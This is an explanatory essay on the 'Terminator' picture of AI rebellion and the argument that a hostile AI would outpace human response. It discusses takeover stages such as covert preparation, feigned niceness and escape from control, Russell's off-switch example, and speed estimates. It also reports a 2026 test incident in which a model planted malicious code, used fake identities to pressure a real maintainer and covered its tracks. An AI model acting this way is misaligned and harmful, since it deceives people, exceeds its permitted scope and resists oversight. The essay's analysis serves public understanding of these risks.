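# The "Terminator" picture of AI rebellion and the argument that a hostile AI would act too fast for people to stop

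## What the film shows and what the argument from speed claims

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence gains control that people cannot reverse. The idea appeared as early as 1920 in *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", in which artificial servants rise up and kill most of humanity. Many people today get their picture of it from *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film, in which a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt down the survivors. Journalists often bring up the film when they cover the dangers of AI. Most prominent people who warn about those dangers wish they would stop, according to skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a regular subject.

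Some people who worry about AI object that the film is too hopeful, because its humans get to fight a war and they win it. According to the argument from speed, a real hostile AI would be so much faster than people that they would be dead or helpless before anyone could organise a defence. A hostile AI is an AI system whose goals lead it to harm or overpower people, whether or not it feels anything towards them.

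### Skynet's war

Most of *The Terminator* takes place in Los Angeles in 1984. A cyborg assassin arrives from 2029 to kill Sarah Connor, a waitress, because her future son John will lead the human resistance against the machines. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the same future, comes back to protect her. The machines' rebellion is backstory, which Reese explains in a few lines that skluug quotes. The defence network computers were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". They became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, and decided "our fate in a microsecond: extermination."

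*Terminator* (Cameron, 1982), a prose outline for the screenplay, describes the war at more length. The computer controls the bombers and launches the missiles, with their nuclear, chemical and germ weapons, and one day it turns the arsenals of both sides on the people who built them. The cities fall, and patrol machines built by robots in automated factories hunt the survivors through the ruins and herd large groups of them into death camps. Then John Connor organises a resistance, storms the camps and begins to win. By 2026 (2029 in the finished film), the computer is losing and, as a last resort, sends the assassin of the title back in time.

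In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the US Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, and the system goes online on 4 August 1997. In the film's words, "human decisions are removed from strategic defense", and Skynet starts to learn at a geometric rate. It becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August, and people panic and try to pull the plug. According to Filmsite's plot summary, Skynet responds by launching missiles at Russian targets, counting on Russia to fire back at the United States. People dispute whether it acts from hatred or self-preservation. According to the screenplay's opening narration, in a text hosted by the digital art organisation Rhizome, three billion people die and the survivors face "a new nightmare, the war against the Machines". The world had nearly six billion people in 1997, so about half survived.

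Cameron's Skynet decides to exterminate humanity in a microsecond, but then fights from August 1997 until its defeat in 2029, about 32 years, without finishing the job. To skluug, the war looks like a "broadly fair fight", in which the machines never do anything particularly clever, such as inventing a technology far better than human weapons. This is probably because there would be no film if people stood no chance. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might not give people such a fair fight. If that is the complaint about the film, skluug argues, then the real danger should be described as "worse than Terminator".

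### Five things that "fast" can mean

Skynet's speed can be given as either a microsecond or 32 years, because the two figures measure different things. The example of a burglary at a jeweller's shop helps to distinguish these kinds of measure.

Thinking speed is how much reasoning an AI does in a given time, compared with a person. For the burglar, it is how quickly he works out how to deal with an unexpected lock. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI abilities rise from roughly human level to far beyond it, just as the burglar went from ordinary thief to master. Preparation time is the period in which a hostile AI gathers the means to attack before it does so openly. The burglar spends this time watching the shop and copying a key. Attack time runs from the first openly harmful act to the point where people can no longer resist. For the burglar, it is the four minutes between breaking the window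 and getting away. Response time is how long people and their machines need to detect an attack, decide what to do and do it. In the burglary, it includes the time for the alarm to go off, for somebody to believe it and for the police to drive across town.

A burglar who takes four minutes will get away if the police need twelve to arrive, even if he is slow-witted. The outcome depends on whether the attack takes less time than the response, and quick thinking matters only to the extent that it changes either time.

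Even a brilliant burglar has to try a copied key in the door to find out whether it turns. An AI would face the same kind of delay whenever it needed to learn something from the physical world. This is the experimental bottleneck, the limit on progress that exists because tests take time however clever the tester is. If the safe opens only when the manager turns a second key, the burglar also faces a chokepoint, a step that cannot proceed without an authorisation or a scarce resource.

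Takeoff speed comes with some theory of its own. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in a passage that Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* quotes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later put rough durations on the idea in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to one of its chapters, reports them, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom's model is a single equation:

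rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so optimisation power grows as the AI improves. In the simplest case, the effort is proportional to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, so intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises quickly enough, growth slows instead. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The guide's author did not think the argument held, and pointed to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had objected that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes.

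None of this determines how fast an attack would be. An AI could become superintelligent in an afternoon and then prepare for ten years, or improve over decades and then attack within an hour. Bostrom's own takeover story separates these stages. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, gives a version in which researchers first build an AI that becomes increasingly good at improving itself and then takes over most of that work. The AI then begins "covert preparation", in which it makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes from human control. It moves openly only after that, "perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition".

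Bostrom thinks that in the preparation stage such an AI might use abilities such as hacking, to steal money and computers, and social manipulation, to win human support. Technological research could give it weapons. Bostrom calls a skill a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, which is a much higher standard than outperforming any one person or government.

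The preparation could also be very long. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy describes an AI that has little reason to hurry because it does not age. It makes itself useful, and people come to depend on it for energy grids, telecommunications, finance and supply chains. By the time it acts openly, resistance is negligible. Such an attack might be short, but more because of the decades of preparation than because the AI thinks quickly.

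Skynet does almost the opposite. Its takeoff lasts 25 days, from going online to self-awareness, and it needs little preparation because people have already given it control of the missiles. Its attack never ends in the sense defined above, since people are still resisting in 2029. They respond too slowly to stop the attack on the first day, but fast enough to fight back over the next three decades.

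### Takeover, collapse and extinction

A hostile AI could also succeed to different degrees. Takeover means that an AI gains control that people cannot reverse, with or without mass killing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the risk as advanced AI that is "misaligned with and able to overpower humanity". Misaligned means that the AI's goals conflict with what people want. The paper separately lists the risk that whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to seize power, which would be a human takeover. Most of humanity could survive either kind. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), two defence computers seize control of the world to end war, using force against people until they obey.

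Social collapse means that government, trade, and supplies of food and power break down across most of the world, while some people survive and may rebuild. Skynet causes such a collapse but never completes a takeover, because the survivors regain control.

Extinction means the death of every human being, which is a far stricter condition than a very large number of deaths. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany. One that killed 99.99 per cent would leave 800,000. *Teens in the Universe*, a Soviet film of 1974, illustrates the difference. Its robots end a planet's population by removing the urge to reproduce, but the people do not die out because some of them were on a space station at the time.

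### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument from speed runs as follows.

1. A hostile AI would think, and act within computer systems, much faster than people.
2. That speed would carry over to the physical world, so that the AI could kill or disable everyone in hours or days.
3. The AI could do without people afterwards.
4. People would have no usable warning.
5. Once the attack began, people could not respond in time.

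Premise 1 covers thinking speed and anything an AI can do through computers alone, such as writing programs, breaking into networks or copying itself. Premise 2 covers how long a physical attack on people would take. The attack could disable people as well as kill them, since people who cannot communicate, move or reach their weapons cannot resist either.

Premise 3 connects what an AI could do with what it would have reason to do. An instrumental goal is something sought because it helps achieve another goal. Staying switched on is the standard example, because an AI that has been switched off cannot finish its task. An AI that depends on human power stations for electricity and human factories for chips would wreck its own plans by killing the people who run them, unless it could replace them first. Cameron gave Skynet this ability from the start with the automated factories.

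The important word in premise 4 is "usable". The people in charge of Skynet had a warning of sorts, since they noticed the change and tried to shut the system down, but the warning came too late. Even a timely warning can be useless if nobody believes it, or if those who do cannot agree on what to do. Premise 5 compares response time with attack time, and the response includes automatic defences as well as human decisions.

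People draw two conclusions from these premises. The strong conclusion is that everyone would be dead within hours of the AI's first open move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has described a version in which everyone dies at the same moment. The weaker conclusion is that people could not stop the AI once it moved. That would still be true if the fighting lasted for months, or if most people survived but were no longer in control.

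The strong conclusion needs all five premises. Premise 2 must hold in its strongest form, in which the AI kills people rather than disabling them, takes hours rather than days, and leaves no survivors, even in remote places. Premise 3 matters for a different reason from the others. Everyone could die even if the AI then stopped running for lack of electricity, but an AI would choose this only if it did not mind shutting down.

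The weaker conclusion needs only premises 4 and 5. It doesn't need premise 2, because a slow attack also succeeds against people who have lost the means to resist. It doesn't need premise 3, because an AI that had won could keep people working in the power stations. Nor does it need premise 1, because an AI could get ahead of a human response through the decades of positioning that Yampolskiy describes, rather than through superior speed. That route relies more on premise 4, however, because the longer an AI spends preparing, the longer people have to notice.

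## Why the Terminator comparison is rejected, and who defends it

The argument from speed assumes an AI that is already hostile, but most of the dispute over *The Terminator* is about why a machine would turn on people at all. Two groups who agree on little else both want the film left out of the discussion. Sceptics think machines will not rebel, so they think the film frightens people needlessly. Worriers think machines might well turn on people, but for reasons quite different from those they see in the film.

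The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic, dismissed the "Robopocalypse" in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). Two other sceptics, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the leading AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, did the same in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). People worried about AI also reject the comparison. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and that the idea of robots developing a deep loathing for humanity was ridiculous. The writer Sam Harris called the Hollywood version a "cartoon fear" when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2018. Yudkowsky replied that people on every side were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

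The worriers' remarks come from the Effective Altruism Forum post by skluug, who quotes them to disagree with them. skluug argues that the film and the serious worry rest on the same two ideas, that people may one day build an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Nobody who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is asking about the film's silly time travel.

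In the post, skluug also suggests a less flattering reason why worriers reject the comparison, which is embarrassment. People find the film silly, so worriers say the danger is nothing like it to avoid looking silly themselves. skluug considers this both dishonest and bad tactics. Someone who hears "it's not like Terminator" and then hears about machines killing everyone will wonder what they have misunderstood. Films have sometimes helped a cause. The philosopher Toby Ord has said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* attracted wide attention at about the time that work on asteroid preparedness won political support, though he was not optimistic about repeating that success with other risks.

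### Whether Skynet hates anyone

Piper and Harris both object that the film's machines are malicious, while real ones would have no reason to be. According to skluug, they misread the film, because Skynet acts to protect itself.

The dialogue mostly supports this. In the first film, Reese explains that Skynet saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side". In the second, its operators try to shut it down before it launches anything. Neither speech mentions hatred or resentment. Reese is repeating hearsay ("They say it got smart"), but the account in the second film comes mostly from one of Skynet's own machines, which should be better informed. The post suggests that critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, whose machine villain gives an impassioned speech calling humanity a plague.

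The post also makes the stronger claim that Skynet is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to pursue the same few instrumental goals. The dialogue supports this claim less well, because neither speech mentions any further goal that Skynet's survival would serve. Skynet may want to go on defending the United States, which it could not do once unplugged, but that is a guess. In the second film it fights to survive, but the film doesn't explain why it wants to. So a worrier who dislikes spontaneous motives in machines can still object, though to a spontaneous wish to survive instead of spontaneous hatred.

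*2001: A Space Odyssey* is a clearer example. The spaceship's computer, HAL, turns on the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would put the mission at risk.

The sceptics do not think that the films are about hatred either, so none of this answers them. Zador and LeCun describe HAL's attack as self-preservation, and they object that a real machine would have no survival instinct.

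### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Zador and LeCun think that people overestimate the threat because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence alone, they write, does not produce a wish to dominate "any more than horns do". Intelligence helped our primate ancestors to rise in the group and have offspring, so it is understandable that the two came to seem inseparable. But the drive came from natural selection, which AI systems have not been through.

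Their evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. The males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, although males occasionally fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

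Pinker draws the same distinction between being clever and wanting things. Jet planes fly better than eagles, he points out, but nobody expects them to carry off cattle. He argues that an AI designed by people could just as easily resemble the shmoos from the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

These examples show that an intelligent creature need not be domineering. However, people who worry about AI takeover already accept this, and their argument depends on it. If intelligence brings no goals with it, a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including an unkind one. They claim that a machine with an ordinary goal might seek power as a means to it. Even the male elephants loosely fit this claim, since on Zador and LeCun's account they fight to mate.

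### The machine that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, made this point to LeCun in a Facebook discussion of the article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the text.

Russell's example is a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which a machine chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. The machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the machine off, and the machine has a button that switches off the person. According to Russell, the best solution necessarily includes pressing the button.

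Let R be the value of the coffee and p the chance that the person switches off the machine before it has fetched it.

expected reward if the machine leaves the button alone = (1 − p) × R

expected reward if it presses the button = R

Pressing is better whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million. The calculation doesn't involve hatred or ambition. As Russell put it in an earlier magazine interview, a machine "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

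The machine faces no penalty for pressing the button in this example. If there were a penalty, c, in the same units as the value of the coffee, the machine would press only when p × R is greater than c. Much of LeCun and Zador's reply can be read as a claim that c would be large.

Zador questioned whether killing the human would be the robot's best solution. People might retaliate, or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots, and either would make killing risky. A machine powerful enough to have nothing to fear would also have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Zador compared the killer coffee robot to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but unnatural. Russell was not reassured by the force field, because a machine that nobody can ever switch off is one of the things safety researchers are trying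 to avoid. Such a machine could amount to a takeover even if it killed no one.

LeCun would rely on the machine's designers to build in safeguards. He thought they would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more later. He also argued that a machine told to fetch coffee would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. If all this failed, people could attack the machine physically, much as a virus can kill a person without being clever. They could also build a second AI solely to neutralise the first, and LeCun thought the second would win every time if it had similar computing resources. These last two measures would be used against a machine that had already turned hostile, so they would work only if people had time to use them.

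A safeguard of this kind can fail if its designers set the penalty too low. Suppose that the coffee is worth 100, that there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch the machine off, and that the penalty for pressing the button is 5. The machine gains only 1 by pressing, so it leaves the person alone. If the designers later give it a task worth 1,000 and forget to raise the penalty, it gains 10 by pressing, so it presses.

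Russell thought that people make mistakes like this constantly, and gave the example of social media systems that try to maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that a very powerful system had been running with the wrong objective. LeCun found it unremarkable, because people had noticed bad side effects and fixed them, as they do with any new technology.

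They are both right about Facebook, where people had time to notice what was going wrong. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the discussion, doubted that there would always be time. Bengio wrote that weak agents with mistaken goals do limited, local damage, but that more powerful ones could threaten the whole of society, with little time or warning to react. Bengio suspected that a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

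Russell's calculation is correct, and neither opponent found an error in it. It shows that a machine can have a reason to harm people without anyone giving it a survival instinct, a point Zador and LeCun's article had overlooked. But it does not show that anyone would build a machine with such a crude goal, or that killing people would be the easiest way for a real machine to achieve its goal.

In Popular Science, Pinker had made a similar complaint about stupidity. In one well-known kind of story, people tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town because nobody mentioned the residents. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI that is brilliant but cannot work out what its owners meant. He considers understanding what people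 mean to be part of intelligence, so he thinks a really intelligent machine would not make that mistake.

### Robot bodies and the uneven fight

Another complaint is that the film makes people picture metal skeletons with guns, when a dangerous AI might have no body. Dylan Matthews's Vox article "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." drew on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the second, AI systems seek influence until human society breaks down. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied, in a comment that skluug quotes, that controlling the military was a central example of influence, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

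The complaint is right about the danger but a little unfair to the film, in which Skynet kills most of its victims with missiles rather than robots.

Pinker thinks an AI's lack of a body is a good reason not to worry, because without human cooperation it would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a faster chip for itself but then has to manufacture it, which takes a factory full of specialised equipment, a great deal of energy and materials from around the world. Pinker also gives the example of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which a crew member disables with a screwdriver when it rebels.

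Naam's example is a good objection to scenarios in which an AI has to act alone. But an AI might get people to cooperate by paying or deceiving them, or take over equipment they have already connected to a network. Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, argues that AIs could defeat humanity even if they started without bodies.

A different kind of complaint is that the film's war is too even. People who make it accept that the machine would be hostile and dispute only the outcome. In the post, skluug accepts this complaint but does not treat superintelligence as essential to the case for worrying about AI. An AI with more power than people and different goals would be enough.

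### Whether the picture distracts from present harms

Zador and LeCun also object that worrying about the Terminator "distracts us from the very real risks of AI". The risks they list include AI weapons, growing inequality and job losses, with one estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs might eventually disappear. In the Facebook discussion, Zador repeated that killer robots were a distraction, but conceded that they might be a metaphor for everything frightening about the technology.

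The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other worries. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, was published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various risks.

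The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry by a wide margin. This is good evidence against the distraction claim if the claim is about what the public cares about just after reading the news. It is weaker evidence about attention over months or years, because a survey experiment cannot show how newspapers would divide their limited front-page space or how governments would divide the time of their limited staff.

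### A real attack without apparent malice

When LeCun and Russell argued in 2019, LeCun could fairly say that almost no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance, and it could then only carry out its task. AI agents now work on long tasks by themselves, and in July 2026 one attacked strangers while trying to complete an exercise.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested how well various models could hack by having each one try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately gave the models access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

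UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes the worst of these runs. Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When the proposed change was challenged in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

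Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. UK AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of the model's persistence with a difficult task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the task look impossible within the permitted limits. But the model also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed to succeed.

One possible excuse for Mythos 5 is that it may have believed the people it was targeting were characters in the exercise, since it had called them "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for UK AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. An AI on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer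 was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. Even with all 16, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every replay. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

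Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers have such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all favouring the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They think the motive was probably to complete the task, but warn that this is difficult to analyse.

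They also tried eight models on 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, but it usually said that its tool results were fabricated, so it may not have thought that anyone real was involved. The other six models ranged from 0 to 8 per cent. When Mythos 5 made no attempt, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

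This counts against Pinker's argument about misunderstanding. Mythos 5 could work out that the attack would hurt a real person, and said so when asked, but it still attacked. So a machine can understand what people want and still fail to act on it. LeCun's position holds up somewhat better. A blunt instruction stopped most of the attacks, as one would expect if safeguards work, but it failed three times in 25, which would be little comfort with a more dangerous machine. The test may understate how well such an instruction works, because it appeared halfway through a summary of the model's work, and developers would normally put it in the model's original orders.

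The incident supports the general idea behind Russell's coffee machine, that an AI can set out to harm people because they are useful or in the way, with no sign that it dislikes them. It does not support the prediction about off switches, because the maintainer was no threat to Mythos 5 and the replays did not test whether it wanted to survive. There is also no sign that it wanted power for its own sake. Even the conclusion that it was trying to finish its task relies heavily on its written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what drove it. All of this happened in hacking exercises, where the task is to attack systems. The incident was far smaller than a war on humanity, and one careful maintainer was enough to keep the code out.

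Zador and LeCun could still be right that no AI will ever want to overpower people, but the argument from speed applies if even one does. If such an AI existed, whether because of a badly chosen goal, a failure in training or somebody's deliberate choice, its feelings about people would matter much less than what it could do to them and how quickly.

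## How much faster than people an AI thinks

The largest figures for an AI's thinking speed come from comparing brain cells with computer chips. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* includes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom wrote that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. A modern processor runs at about 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second.

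2,000,000,000 / 200 = 10,000,000

Signals also travel faster in a computer. Nerve fibres carry them at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light, about 2.5 million times faster.

Bostrom was comparing components, but other people have taken ten million as the number of times faster an AI would think. The AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates this with a slow-motion film of people in a station who barely move while a train comes to a stop. Critch asks viewers to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than people, so that one year for people would be like ten million years for the AI systems. To such systems, people would seem as still as plants or rocks.

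The camera apparently took 1,300 frames a second, so playing the film at 50 frames a second slows events only 26 times, far less than ten million. If events were slowed ten million times, a two-minute film would cover 12 millionths of a second, and nobody in it would visibly move.

### Why clock speed is the wrong measure

A processor's clock is a regular pulse that keeps its circuits in step, and a cycle is the time between pulses. Very little happens in one cycle. The post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* adds up the delays on the A100, an Nvidia chip for AI work that runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles a second. Fetching data from the chip's nearest shared memory takes about 30 cycles, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350.

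Language models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices. Even the smallest multiplication takes the chip about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 clock cycles, and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. To produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, a typical model must run through around 100 layers in order, because each layer needs the results of the one before. Each layer involves at least two multiplications in a row.

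100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

The model produces 50 tokens a second, and each takes about 28 million clock cycles. If each token counts as one step, the AI takes fewer steps per second than a neuron, and the ten-million-fold advantage disappears.

That comparison somewhat understates the AI's speed, because producing a token is a much bigger step than one firing of a neuron. A single matrix multiplication is a closer match, since it does the work of a whole layer of artificial neurons. The chip can do 10,000 of those in a row each second, 50 times a neuron's 200 firings. This comparison is also rough, and the true ratio could be well above or below 50, but it is very unlikely to be near ten million on this hardware.

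The post goes further and concludes that there is "no meaningful sense" in which current models think faster than people. Part of the reasoning is that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, enough to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But even if the brain has that capacity, nobody can speak or write at anything like 1,000 tokens a second.

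Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give much larger figures in the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to one page, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, the laws of physics would allow a mind to run at least tens of thousands of times faster than a human one, and perhaps millions or billions of times. The lowest figure comes from a calculation like Bostrom's, which assumes that transistors switch a billion times a second, that neurons fire a hundred times a second, and that it takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one firing.

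1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

The page calls 1,000 a generous allowance, but the A100 spends about 141,000 cycles on each large multiplication. This difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between 10,000 and 50.

The larger figure is a claim about what is physically possible, not a forecast, so this does not refute it. In the comments on the clock-speed post, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated that custom hardware could run a model about a million times faster than a brain. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, the hardware would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as Nvidia's H100 chip. Another commenter objected that signals would take too long to cross a chip that large, and the engineer proposed thousands of smaller chips with optical links. But the engineer did not expect anyone to build such a system, because slower machines that share their hardware between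 many users earn more money.

### Counting words instead

A more direct way to estimate thinking speed is to time how fast the models write. In autumn 2026, the *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, listed output speeds of 30 tokens a second for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67 for GPT-6 Astra and 94 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Special chips have pushed some models well past 50 tokens a second. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed. The service uses Cerebras chips, and OpenAI offered it first to a small group of customers. Cerebras hardware also ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens a second, 23 times the median for other providers, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). So the limit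 of 50 a second applied to the ordinary chips of a few years ago. The commenters who expected special hardware to beat it were right, though so far by a factor of about 20 rather than a million.

A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, read silently at about 240, and type at about 60 if they are quick. These rates vary a lot from person to person, so the ratios in the table are rough.

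| Model | Tokens per second | Words per second | Against speaking | Against reading | Against fast typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 | 23 | 9 times | 6 times | 23 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 50 | 20 times | 13 times | 50 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 71 | 28 times | 18 times | 71 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 560 | 225 times | 140 times | 560 times |

The first three rows make the models look slightly faster than they are, because they leave out the wait before the first token. Artificial Analysis has included that wait since 3 November 2026, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 45 tokens a second on the new measure, at the model's highest effort setting.

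Speaking is probably the fairest comparison for an AI that reasons in words, but people do much of their thinking without words, and a model may need far more words than a person to reach the same conclusion. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra takes about 200 seconds to begin its answer. At 45 tokens a second, it could write about 6,750 words of reasoning in that time. A person would need 45 minutes to say that many words aloud, but might also see the answer immediately or never find it.

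A model reads faster than it writes, because it can process the words of a document in parallel but has to write one token at a time, each depending on those before it. The leaderboard's standard test at the time used a prompt of about 10,000 tokens, or 7,500 words. GPT-6.1 Terra, with its reasoning switched off, began to reply in about one second. A person would need half an hour to read the prompt, so the ratio for reading is closer to 2,000.

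For some work, an AI can be millions of times faster than a person, or more. A comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that computers multiply numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. An AI that can write a program to sort records or test passwords can do that part of a job at the full speed of the processor, but it has to use its own slower reasoning for the parts that need judgement.

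An AI can also be slow when it first gains a new ability. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at about the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to another comment on the post, a program on an ordinary computer could match the best players only if it had far more time to think than they did. Today's language models show a similar trade-off between speed and quality. On Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at its lowest effort setting, taking 3.1 minutes per task, and 57 at its highest, taking 19.2 minutes. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads a later edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* with 65, takes 41.5 minutes per task. The first AI clever enough to plan a takeover might therefore be one of the slower ones.

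*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, describes a "powerful AI" that could arrive within a few years and would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. That range fits the measurements fairly well, since most leading models already write at 10 to 30 times the speed of speech and the fastest service has passed 100. The essay is less consistent elsewhere, where it describes AI as working "hundreds of times faster than humans" but taking only ten cognitive actions for each human one. Either way, the part of premise 1 about thinking holds up, although for reasoning in words, "much faster" currently means tens or hundreds of times faster. Critch's film, slowed 26 times, is therefore a good illustration of the AI systems of 2026, but not of the ten-million-fold difference in speed it was meant to show.

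### The crisis meeting

Suppose a government learns that an AI has begun to misbehave, and ministers meet for an hour to decide whether to shut down its data centre. If the AI thinks N times as fast as a person, it can do N hours' worth of human thinking during the meeting.

In one hour of human time, an AI thinking at 20 times human speed does 20 hours of thinking. At 100 times, it does 100 hours, or a little over four days. At 10,000 times, a figure used in the *If Anyone Builds It* material, it does about 14 months, and at ten million times, about 1,100 years.

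Even the smallest of these speed advantages would be useful. In an hour-long meeting where only one minister talks at a time, the ministers say about 9,000 words. GPT-6 Astra could write 180,000 in the same hour, enough to fill two novels. With four days to think, an AI could work out a reply to every decision the ministers were at all likely to take, and check each reply for mistakes. It is much harder to say what it would do with 1,100 years. It would get no new information about the ministers after the first century, and would run out of useful things to think about them long before then.

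How much thinking the AI can do depends as much on the length of the meeting as on the speed ratio. If the first minister to arrive had ordered the power cut and someone had carried it out within a minute, an AI at 100 times human speed would have had the equivalent of an hour and 40 minutes to think, and one at ten million times would have had 19 years.

### One fast thinker or many copies

An AI company can also get more thinking done by running more copies of a model. The limit of 50 tokens a second applied to a single chain of reasoning, and the same chips could work on many other chains in the 20 milliseconds each token took. Amodei expects that a company will be able to run millions of copies of a powerful AI, and Karnofsky's estimate is higher.

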